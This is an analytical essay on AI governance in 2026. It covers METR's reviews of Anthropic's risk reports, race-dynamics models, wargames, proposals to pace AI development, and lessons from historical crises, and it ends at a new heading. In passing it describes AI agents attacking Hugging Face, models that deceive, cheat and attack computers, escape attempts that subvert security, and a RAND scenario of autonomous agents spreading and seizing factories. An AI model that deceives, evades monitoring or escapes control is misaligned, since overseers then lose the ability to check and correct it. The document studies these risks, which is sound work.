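On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. If the state wins, other companies will have a strong reason to secure their tests. But a lawsuit can take years, and a consumer protection inquiry is an indirect way to find out whether anyone can still control an AI system.

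So far the record fits Soares's view better for governments than for companies. A commenter defending him had explained that Soares placed more hope in companies than in governments. But even the companies' measures mostly addressed the circumstances of particular incidents, such as internet access during tests. The slower training goes further, but its effect is hard to judge without figures. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

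### A low risk for an uncomfortable reason

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the evidence could still support "very low". An outsider could reasonably have taken the change as an alarm or as a minor correction.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was "low", but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples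 that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is much less reassuring than the word "low" implies. If the models were safe mainly because of what they couldn't do, that reassurance stops holding as they improve. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed models from mid-July, and Anthropic has been improving its models at about twice the old rate.

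The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was fairly light. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and none of the reviewers' conclusions changed during its checks.

METR's November review of the report's section on AI that automates research found that the same July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra explains that the threshold is crossed when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

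Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

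The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A warning threshold isn't much use if a company can stay below it by rounding down. The public wording was defensible, but it hid the most useful information: nobody could tell whether the threshold had already been met. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

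METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had also concluded that an earlier report, the February edition, didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic let METR see much more for the later report, but kept most of the key evidence from the public.

### Whether 2026 was a success

People who think the system is working can point out that companies disclosed embarrassing failures, and that outsiders investigated one of them within weeks and corrected the first account of it. METR thinks the OpenAI investigation set an excellent precedent. Amodei, whose reply to a critic appears in Mowshowitz's article, argues that Anthropic has made many costly decisions for safety, such as delaying Claude Mythos and supporting state AI laws. He thinks a company can raise industry standards much more effectively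 if it is at the frontier.

Critics answer that the companies still control the evidence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. The argument about authority is stronger, because Anthropic's decision not to veto METR's findings doesn't oblige it to act on them.

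METR acknowledges that a related concern affected some of its drafting and redaction choices. Its investigators knew that a harsh report on the break-in might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* proposed giving investigators of serious AI incidents the kind of access that US crash investigators get, by law if necessary. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

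The critics' simplest argument is that development didn't stop. They can cite Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which covered METR's finding that the pace had doubled. This is weaker evidence against the September measures than it appears, because METR's figure covers a whole year and a few weeks of slower training would barely change it. It does show that nothing before September had slowed Anthropic much.

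On balance, the incidents of 2026 led to more openness than Soares's argument implied, but the response was not proportionate to what the evaluators reported. The companies fixed the problems they found while continuing to build systems that could cause new ones. Whether that is reckless depends largely on how much time is left, which the warnings did not make clear.

### What kind of incident would be enough

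According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a convincing warning would require developers to catch a model subverting security measures in a way that only makes sense if it is misaligned and trying to escape. The incident would have to show both impressive ability and clear misalignment, and a weaker incident probably wouldn't be enough. The attack on Hugging Face showed the ability, but the misalignment it showed was of a kind that many people could attribute to a badly designed test.

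Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any AI behaviour will be both unmistakable and survivable, so they think it would be a mistake to wait for one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also advises against waiting, but for a different reason. Its author recognised the arrival of a computer that could talk as a warning only because of years spent working out beforehand what such an event would mean. Other warnings failed because even experts couldn't agree at the time on what was happening. If that is right, no incident is enough by itself, and a clear one could backfire by convincing governments that AI is too powerful to leave to their rivals.

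People with more faith in institutions would accept a less dramatic warning. Cotra wants companies to publish evidence about risk that outsiders can check, because nobody can verify safety claims that rest on private judgment. A measurement could then serve as a warning before anything went wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that companies would act on such a warning. If a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expects they would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

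The November finding is a small test of that prediction. A company could make such a threshold harder to ignore by deciding in advance who takes the measurement, what the company must do when the threshold is crossed, and whether a measurement of 1.97 counts as reaching a threshold of 2.

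## Whether rivals can slow down in time

A company can accept that its AI has crossed a warning threshold and still refuse to pause, because its rivals might not pause. If it leads by three months and pauses for six while its rivals continue, it resumes three months behind. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leader's two American competitors trail by only a month, so a six-week pause would put it behind both. The leader's staff could sincerely believe both that the model is dangerous and that pausing would let someone less careful shape the future.

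A company that pauses also gives up more progress as AI research speeds up. At the old pace, a company that gave up a three-month lead lost three months' worth of progress. At Anthropic's doubled pace it would lose six months' worth, and at ten times the old pace two and a half years' worth. A pause therefore looks most like conceding to rivals when the danger is growing fastest.

Several months is long enough to bargain with a rival, sabotage its data centres or pass a law that binds every company in a country, though perhaps not to do any of these well.

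### How a close race erodes safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Teams in their model differ in capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind which of them wins safely, while those with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

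Suppose two companies know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5. The leader picks a safety level of 0.6. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The follower does better by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which lets it finish first with an expected payoff of almost 0.4. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to cut its safety below 0.2 to overtake, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader therefore finishes first, with a 60% chance of disaster.

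In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams more information about each other's progress. If a company knows how far ahead its rival is, it also knows which precautions it must drop to win. This is a problem for proposals that AI companies publish more about their progress.

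Racing leaves both companies worse off. In the worked case, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If the follower could make a binding promise not to race, the leader could take every precaution, and their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But each would need to check that the other was keeping its word, which requires the same information that makes an uncontrolled race worse. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's victory, however safe it is, so it has no reason to promise anything unless the leader shares the benefits.

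The model's biggest simplification is that each team chooses its safety level once. Over months or years, a company could slow down a little, see whether others follow, and then decide whether to slow down more.

The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it can be an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. Recruiting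 probably spreads practices that are visible and easy to adopt, but it seems much less likely to persuade a competitor to give up half a year.

### Rehearsals for a crisis

Tabletop exercises let people practise such choices by playing officials or company leaders as a scenario unfolds. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of them for *AI 2027*. Larsen, Dean and colleagues also drew on exercises for *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding the race. Both teams used the games to develop their stories and did not report the results of each game, so readers can't tell how often players slowed down.

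In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all racing to build radically transformative AI. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years and found that players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could also change the course of a game. These findings rest on the facilitators' experience, and they can't show how likely a race is because the game starts with everyone racing.

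The research organisation RAND has run its own series of exercises since 2025. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. A typical exercise lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players. In many runs, the players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and advise the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence learns that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

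Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed that whoever got there first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. All the players were responding to the same scenario, so better intelligence about China's programme might not have settled their disagreement.

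In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators confirm that the attackers are autonomous AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the scenario, held over two months from spring 2025, in another *Infinite Potential* report.

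Players' preferred response to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, so blaming the wrong culprit for even a week might ruin the cooperation it needed the week after. Players looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Many also thought that once the agents had spread that far, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

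The Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former US officials. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Everybody played an American, so the exercise offers no evidence about how China would respond. RAND designed it to find gaps in American preparations and made small changes to the scenario between runs. The exercise can't show how likely cooperation is, but it does show one way cooperation could fail even if neither government wants a race.

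In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI also held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's preliminary report on the exercise, urges governments to start work on the hardest scenarios immediately because there may be little time. However, one day of discussion is weak evidence for any particular policy.

### Anthropic tries to slow down

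The best-known real attempt to slow the race began with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that, after the Hugging Face break-in, he feared a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

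Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviors. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

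His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each company would admit outside evaluators on terms like those Anthropic has given METR. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as these could be verified. The second and third steps depend on the evaluators, because no company can rely on a competitor's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

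In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

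Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

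Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public announcement, someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing Anthropic's original schedule.

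### How waits add up

Two analyses estimate how much time these measures would gain: Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay | Source |
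| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
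| 60–90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Pausing pretraining for six weeks causes a delay of only two or three days because the company's other research continues. When the training run starts, it uses methods improved by six more weeks of research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a delay several times as long would be short.

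A waiting period can delay AI development by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. Suppose every model makes research twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the previous model do the work that the new one would have let them do in seven days, so each wait sets them back seven days. After six models they have lost 42 days, three times the length of a single wait. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same effect makes the delay longer for superintelligence than for a superhuman AI researcher, since more models come before it.

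Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a total delay of 84 days from a 14-day wait for each of six models. He assumes, generously to Amodei, that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock find a shorter delay because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

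In his figures for the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could perhaps avoid the wait by releasing ten modest upgrades, none significant by itself. The wait also slows only the companies that observe it. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, superintelligence may arrive on nearly the same date, but at a different company.

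Even the 60-day wait gains much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. It gains about 2.1 days for each day of waiting, so gaining a year at that rate would take a wait of nearly six months. The wait needed is probably longer, because the 14-day wait gains 2.6 days per day and the gain per day seems to shrink as waits get longer.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models until their developers have improved safety. He thinks that, given the current state of the science, judgments about whether a model is safe enough will inevitably be contentious. With a cap, regulators could at least measure how much computing power a company uses.

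### Whether to stop alone

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50. After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with a rough calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

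That holds only if stopping doesn't influence anyone else. Suppose a slowdown by every company would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of getting the others to slow down too. If the rivals were only slightly more dangerous than Anthropic, with a 75% chance of a good outcome, that threshold would fall to 25%.

So the case for continuing depends heavily on how a company judges its competitors, and companies do this poorly. Larsen and colleagues suspect that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger and go ahead partly because each considers their own company the lesser evil, which can't be true of all of them.

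Lifland argues for a pause mainly because of its effect on China. He wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show that it is serious about negotiating. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. His proposal is easier to defend than an unconditional halt because it includes a plan for what to do if nobody follows.

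### Laws and deadlines

A law could spare each company from having to guess what the others will do, but it might not pass in time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow, while Lifland and colleagues expect companies to develop a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless they deliberately slow down.

| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Main content |
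| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In Congress since September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced development |
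| Manchester Compact | A British proposal of November 2026 | International principles on human control of AI |

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose and check what they are doing. New York's applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, which is unlikely to deter a company that believes it is months from superintelligence. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents may do more good, because officials would learn of an incident while they could still respond.

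Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a company could automate its research the year before its first audit under the law.

The congressional bill would intervene much more directly, outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Representative Greg Casar, one of its sponsors, has called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).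 That ban would target the feedback loop itself, but legislators would have to decide where the loop begins. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years in routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model could design its successor without any human taking part or understanding the design.

Congress could also delay regulation by blocking state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they obey the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. Letting states legislate helps when time is short, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws while Congress has been arguing.

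The British plan depends on persuading other governments. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. If the talks take most of 2027, Britain could end the year with principles but no law to enforce them.

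In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why a binding treaty would be harder still. Governments controlled the development of nuclear weapons, which took decades and needed large, visible facilities. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may have changed by the time negotiators agree. Countries can agree more easily on confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstandings without limiting anyone. The United States and China took such a step in September 2026 with a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help two governments work out who was behind an attack like the one in RAND's exercise, but it can't slow the race.

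### A deal, a threat or a lead

Governments would also have to decide what to use the time for. A RAND paper summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) identifies seven possible US strategies, from suppressing every rival to a worldwide moratorium. Much of the current debate is about three approaches: an agreement with China, the threat of sabotage, and a national lead.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues, recommends an agreement but does not forecast one. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computing power. Even in the scenario, the agreement succeeds only just in time.

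The best argument for the deal is that it addresses two dangers. Countries can see one another's research and enforce limits on it, so AI is less likely to escape control. The deal also keeps any single company or leader from commanding the world's only superintelligences. It would also gain eleven years, compared with about four months for a 60-day wait.

Its main weakness is that the deal comes in 2029, two years after some of the same forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research. They want a similar deal sooner, but that would leave negotiators even less time to work out how to verify it. Fujimoto and Benz recall two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will be harmful, although counting chips may be feasible.

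A broken deal could also leave the world worse off. If it collapsed in 2035, there would be dozens of closely matched developers who all knew one another's methods. Those are some of the most dangerous conditions in the race model.

Deterrence by sabotage is attractive because it requires no agreement and could work between governments that don't trust each other at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed the idea under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Fujimoto and Benz define it as a regime, resembling nuclear deterrence, in which rivals use preventive sabotage against any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, and major powers already have hackers who could attack them.

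A threat deters only if both sides can tell when somebody has crossed the line, and a software breakthrough inside a laboratory is far less visible than a missile test. Suppose a project needs two months to go from tolerable to unstoppable, and foreign spies need three months to confirm this. A government that waited for proof would act too late, so a nervous one would attack on weaker evidence and might start a war over a false alarm. This problem gets more serious as AI research speeds up.

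Amodei prefers that the United States keep a lead, and wants it to maintain chip export controls so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. The strongest argument for this approach is that a lead doesn't depend on China's consent, and a country can use it to work on safety. With a 12-month lead, the United States could pause AI development for nine months and still be ahead.

Lifland objects that the lead is much too short. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, while Amodei himself says the American lead is rarely more than a year. Using even that lead to slow down would require holding back every American company at once, since the leading ones are only a few months apart. A rival could also erase the lead in a day by stealing the newest model.

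Trying to lengthen the lead can also make the rivalry more bitter. Suppose export controls raise the leader's advantage in the race model from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level stays at 0.4, and the follower now has no reason to accept a deal.

According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, RAND advises keeping as many options open as possible, because nobody yet knows whether rivals can restrain themselves, whether sabotage would work or whether anyone can gain a decisive lead. It recommends investing now in ways to monitor AI development, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans. Clark thinks current American policy is closer to spending everything on speeding up AI development and nothing on being able to slow it down.

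Some options close sooner than others because they take longer to prepare. A government can order a cyberattack within days if it already has access to the target, and it can tighten export controls within weeks. Inspectors, trusted measuring equipment and a treaty could take years to put in place. A government that wants the option of a deal in 2028 would have to start building the means to verify one well before it knew whether China would sign.

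## What past crises that lasted months or years can show

Governments have often had only months to respond to a danger they partly understood, while rivals watched and advisers disagreed. Five well-known crises of this kind ended badly, and a sixth, the Soviet blockade of Berlin, ended without a war. Six cases aren't enough to estimate the probability of losing control of AI, but they show which mistakes people make when they have to respond this quickly.

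| Crisis | First serious warning | What people disputed | Hard to reverse from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, 1519–1521 | Hernán Cortés lands, April 1519 | Whether to fight the Spaniards or join them | Early 1521 |
| July Crisis, 28 June–4 August 1914 | Assassination of Franz Ferdinand, 28 June | Whether to punish Serbia by war or negotiate | 28 July–1 August 1914 |
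| Hitler's consolidation of power, January 1933–August 1934 | Hitler's failed coup, November 1923 | Whether his conservative partners could restrain him | Between March 1933 and August 1934 |
| Berlin blockade, June 1948–May 1949 | Soviet limits on traffic to Berlin, spring 1948 | Whether to leave, negotiate or send an armed convoy | Never |
| Financial crisis, August 2007–September 2008 | A French bank freezes three funds, 9 August 2007 | Whether to rescue failing banks | 15 September 2008 |
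| Spread of COVID-19, late December 2019–March 2020 | Unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | Whether the virus justified drastic restrictions | February or March 2020, depending on the country |

The last column involves judgment, and historians would argue with some of the dates.

### Five weeks in 1914, and five days for outsiders

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Annika Mombauer recounts in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* that Serbia's prime minister had apparently passed on a warning of the plot, but officials in Vienna didn't take the warning seriously. Afterwards both governments had reasons to play it down.

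On 5 July, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary even if a war with Serbia grew into a European one. Two days later, ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke that war with demands Serbia could not accept. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, disagreed. The ministers then waited, partly to get the harvest in and partly so that the French president would be at sea, on his way home from Russia, when the demands arrived. Leading figures in Vienna and Berlin went on holiday to avoid raising suspicion.

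Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July 1914 and declared war on 28 July. The crisis lasted 37 days, but for the first 25 the other powers didn't know what they had to respond to, which left them five days to prevent the first declaration of war. An AI company that kept a dangerous result secret could likewise leave everyone else less time to respond.

Serbia accepted nearly all the demands, and even the German emperor, Wilhelm II, thought there was no reason left for war. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed a conference. He would not say whether Britain would fight, because his cabinet was divided and he feared that a promise of support would embolden France and Russia. Mombauer considers it unfair to blame Grey for the war, since he was trying to prevent one, but Germany's leaders mistook his silence for a reassuring sign that Britain might stay out.

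On 1 August 1914, after a misunderstanding by his ambassador in London, Wilhelm briefly believed that Britain would stay neutral and wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, refused. HistoryNet quotes him as saying that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", but adds that a careful plan for an eastern attack existed. According to *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021), however, Moltke had cancelled the large eastern deployment in 1913, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without attacking France first. Germany's political leaders had approved the army's planning. If Stein is right, Wilhelm was asking for an option that Moltke had given up in peacetime the year before.

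The war plans of 1914 made a late change of mind much harder, but they probably didn't cause the war. In *War Planning 1914*, Hamilton stresses that the leaders had strategic aims of their own. Austria-Hungary wanted to stop its empire from breaking up, and Germany feared that France and Russia would soon be too strong to beat. The historian Gordon Martel thinks the choice between peace and war was still open on 1 August. By then, however, Austria-Hungary already had the local war it wanted, and better timetables would not have prevented it.

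### A three-day doubling against a two-week decision

Public reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan, later named COVID-19, appeared on 31 December 2019, and China locked down the surrounding province on 23–24 January 2020. Italy still waited until 9 March to lock down nationally, and Britain until 23 March, even though no enemy was deceiving officials about timing, as one might before a military attack.

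Many people misjudged how fast COVID-19 was spreading. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments imposed restrictions. Most early published estimates had put the doubling time at five to seven days. They also found that the effect of a new restriction typically took at least nine days to show up in the figures, because infected people needed time to fall ill, reach hospital and get a test result.

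Suppose a country has 100 confirmed cases when its ministers start discussing a lockdown. They take two weeks to decide, and nine more days pass before anyone can see whether the lockdown works.

| | Cases if they double every 3 days | Cases if they double every 6 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion starts | 100 | 100 |
| Decision, day 14 | 2,500 | 500 |
| First visible effect, day 23 | 20,000 | 1,400 |

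If cases double every three days, they grow 25-fold during two weeks of discussion and another eightfold during the wait for results. A minister who thought they doubled every six days would expect 100 cases to become 1,400, but they would become 20,000. A twofold error in the doubling time thus makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 14. AI forecasters face the same problem when they estimate the strength of the software feedback loop.

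Heather Hallett, the chair of Britain's Covid inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month", according to RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). Modelling for the inquiry suggests that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%. Growth in cases had probably slowed by then because people were already avoiding one another. If cases had been doubling every three days, they would have grown fivefold in a week, and locking down a week earlier would probably have had a bigger effect.

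The inquiry also found that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if voluntary distancing and isolation had started before 16 March, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Those who delayed because they disliked drastic measures therefore made them more likely.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argues that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. People hope that a slow takeoff would give them time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that governments had all these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Soares's pessimism about warnings is also based on the pandemic, but he looks mainly at what governments failed to do afterwards.

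A reader of Krakovna's post replied that most institutions acted on the pandemic within about two months, which would be fast enough if people had years to deal with AI. That argument works well for a five-year takeoff but poorly for a schedule like that of *AI 2027*. The pandemic response is also somewhat encouraging because democracies closed their schools and offices by the end of March 2020, which hardly anyone would have predicted that January.

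### Thirteen months of repairs

Governments had much longer to respond to the financial crisis. On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value the American mortgage investments they held. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed 13 months later, on 15 September 2008.

Some economists had seen the danger earlier. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan told a meeting of central bankers that the way financiers were paid encouraged them to take hidden risks. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, dismissed the argument as largely misguided. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chair, said the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

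After the freeze, officials dealt with each emergency as it came. When savers queued to empty their accounts at Northern Rock in September 2007, the British government guaranteed the deposits. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Markets calmed each time, so larger and less popular remedies, such as forcing every big bank to raise much more capital, seemed less urgent. AI companies' repairs after the incidents of 2026 could have the same effect.

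The rescues also confused investors. After Bear Stearns, many concluded that the government would save any large bank. It then let Lehman fail, saying it lacked the legal power to prevent this, and rescued the insurer AIG the next day. On 29 September the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue plan, and Congress did not pass a revised version until 3 October. The official American inquiry concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable, although several members dissented.

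This is the least frightening of the five failures because governments still had powerful tools after the crash. They prevented a second Great Depression by lending, guaranteeing and creating money on a huge scale. A central bank can replace money that a bank has lost, but no comparable institution could restore human control of an AI system that had copied itself beyond people's reach.

### Partners who expected to stay in charge

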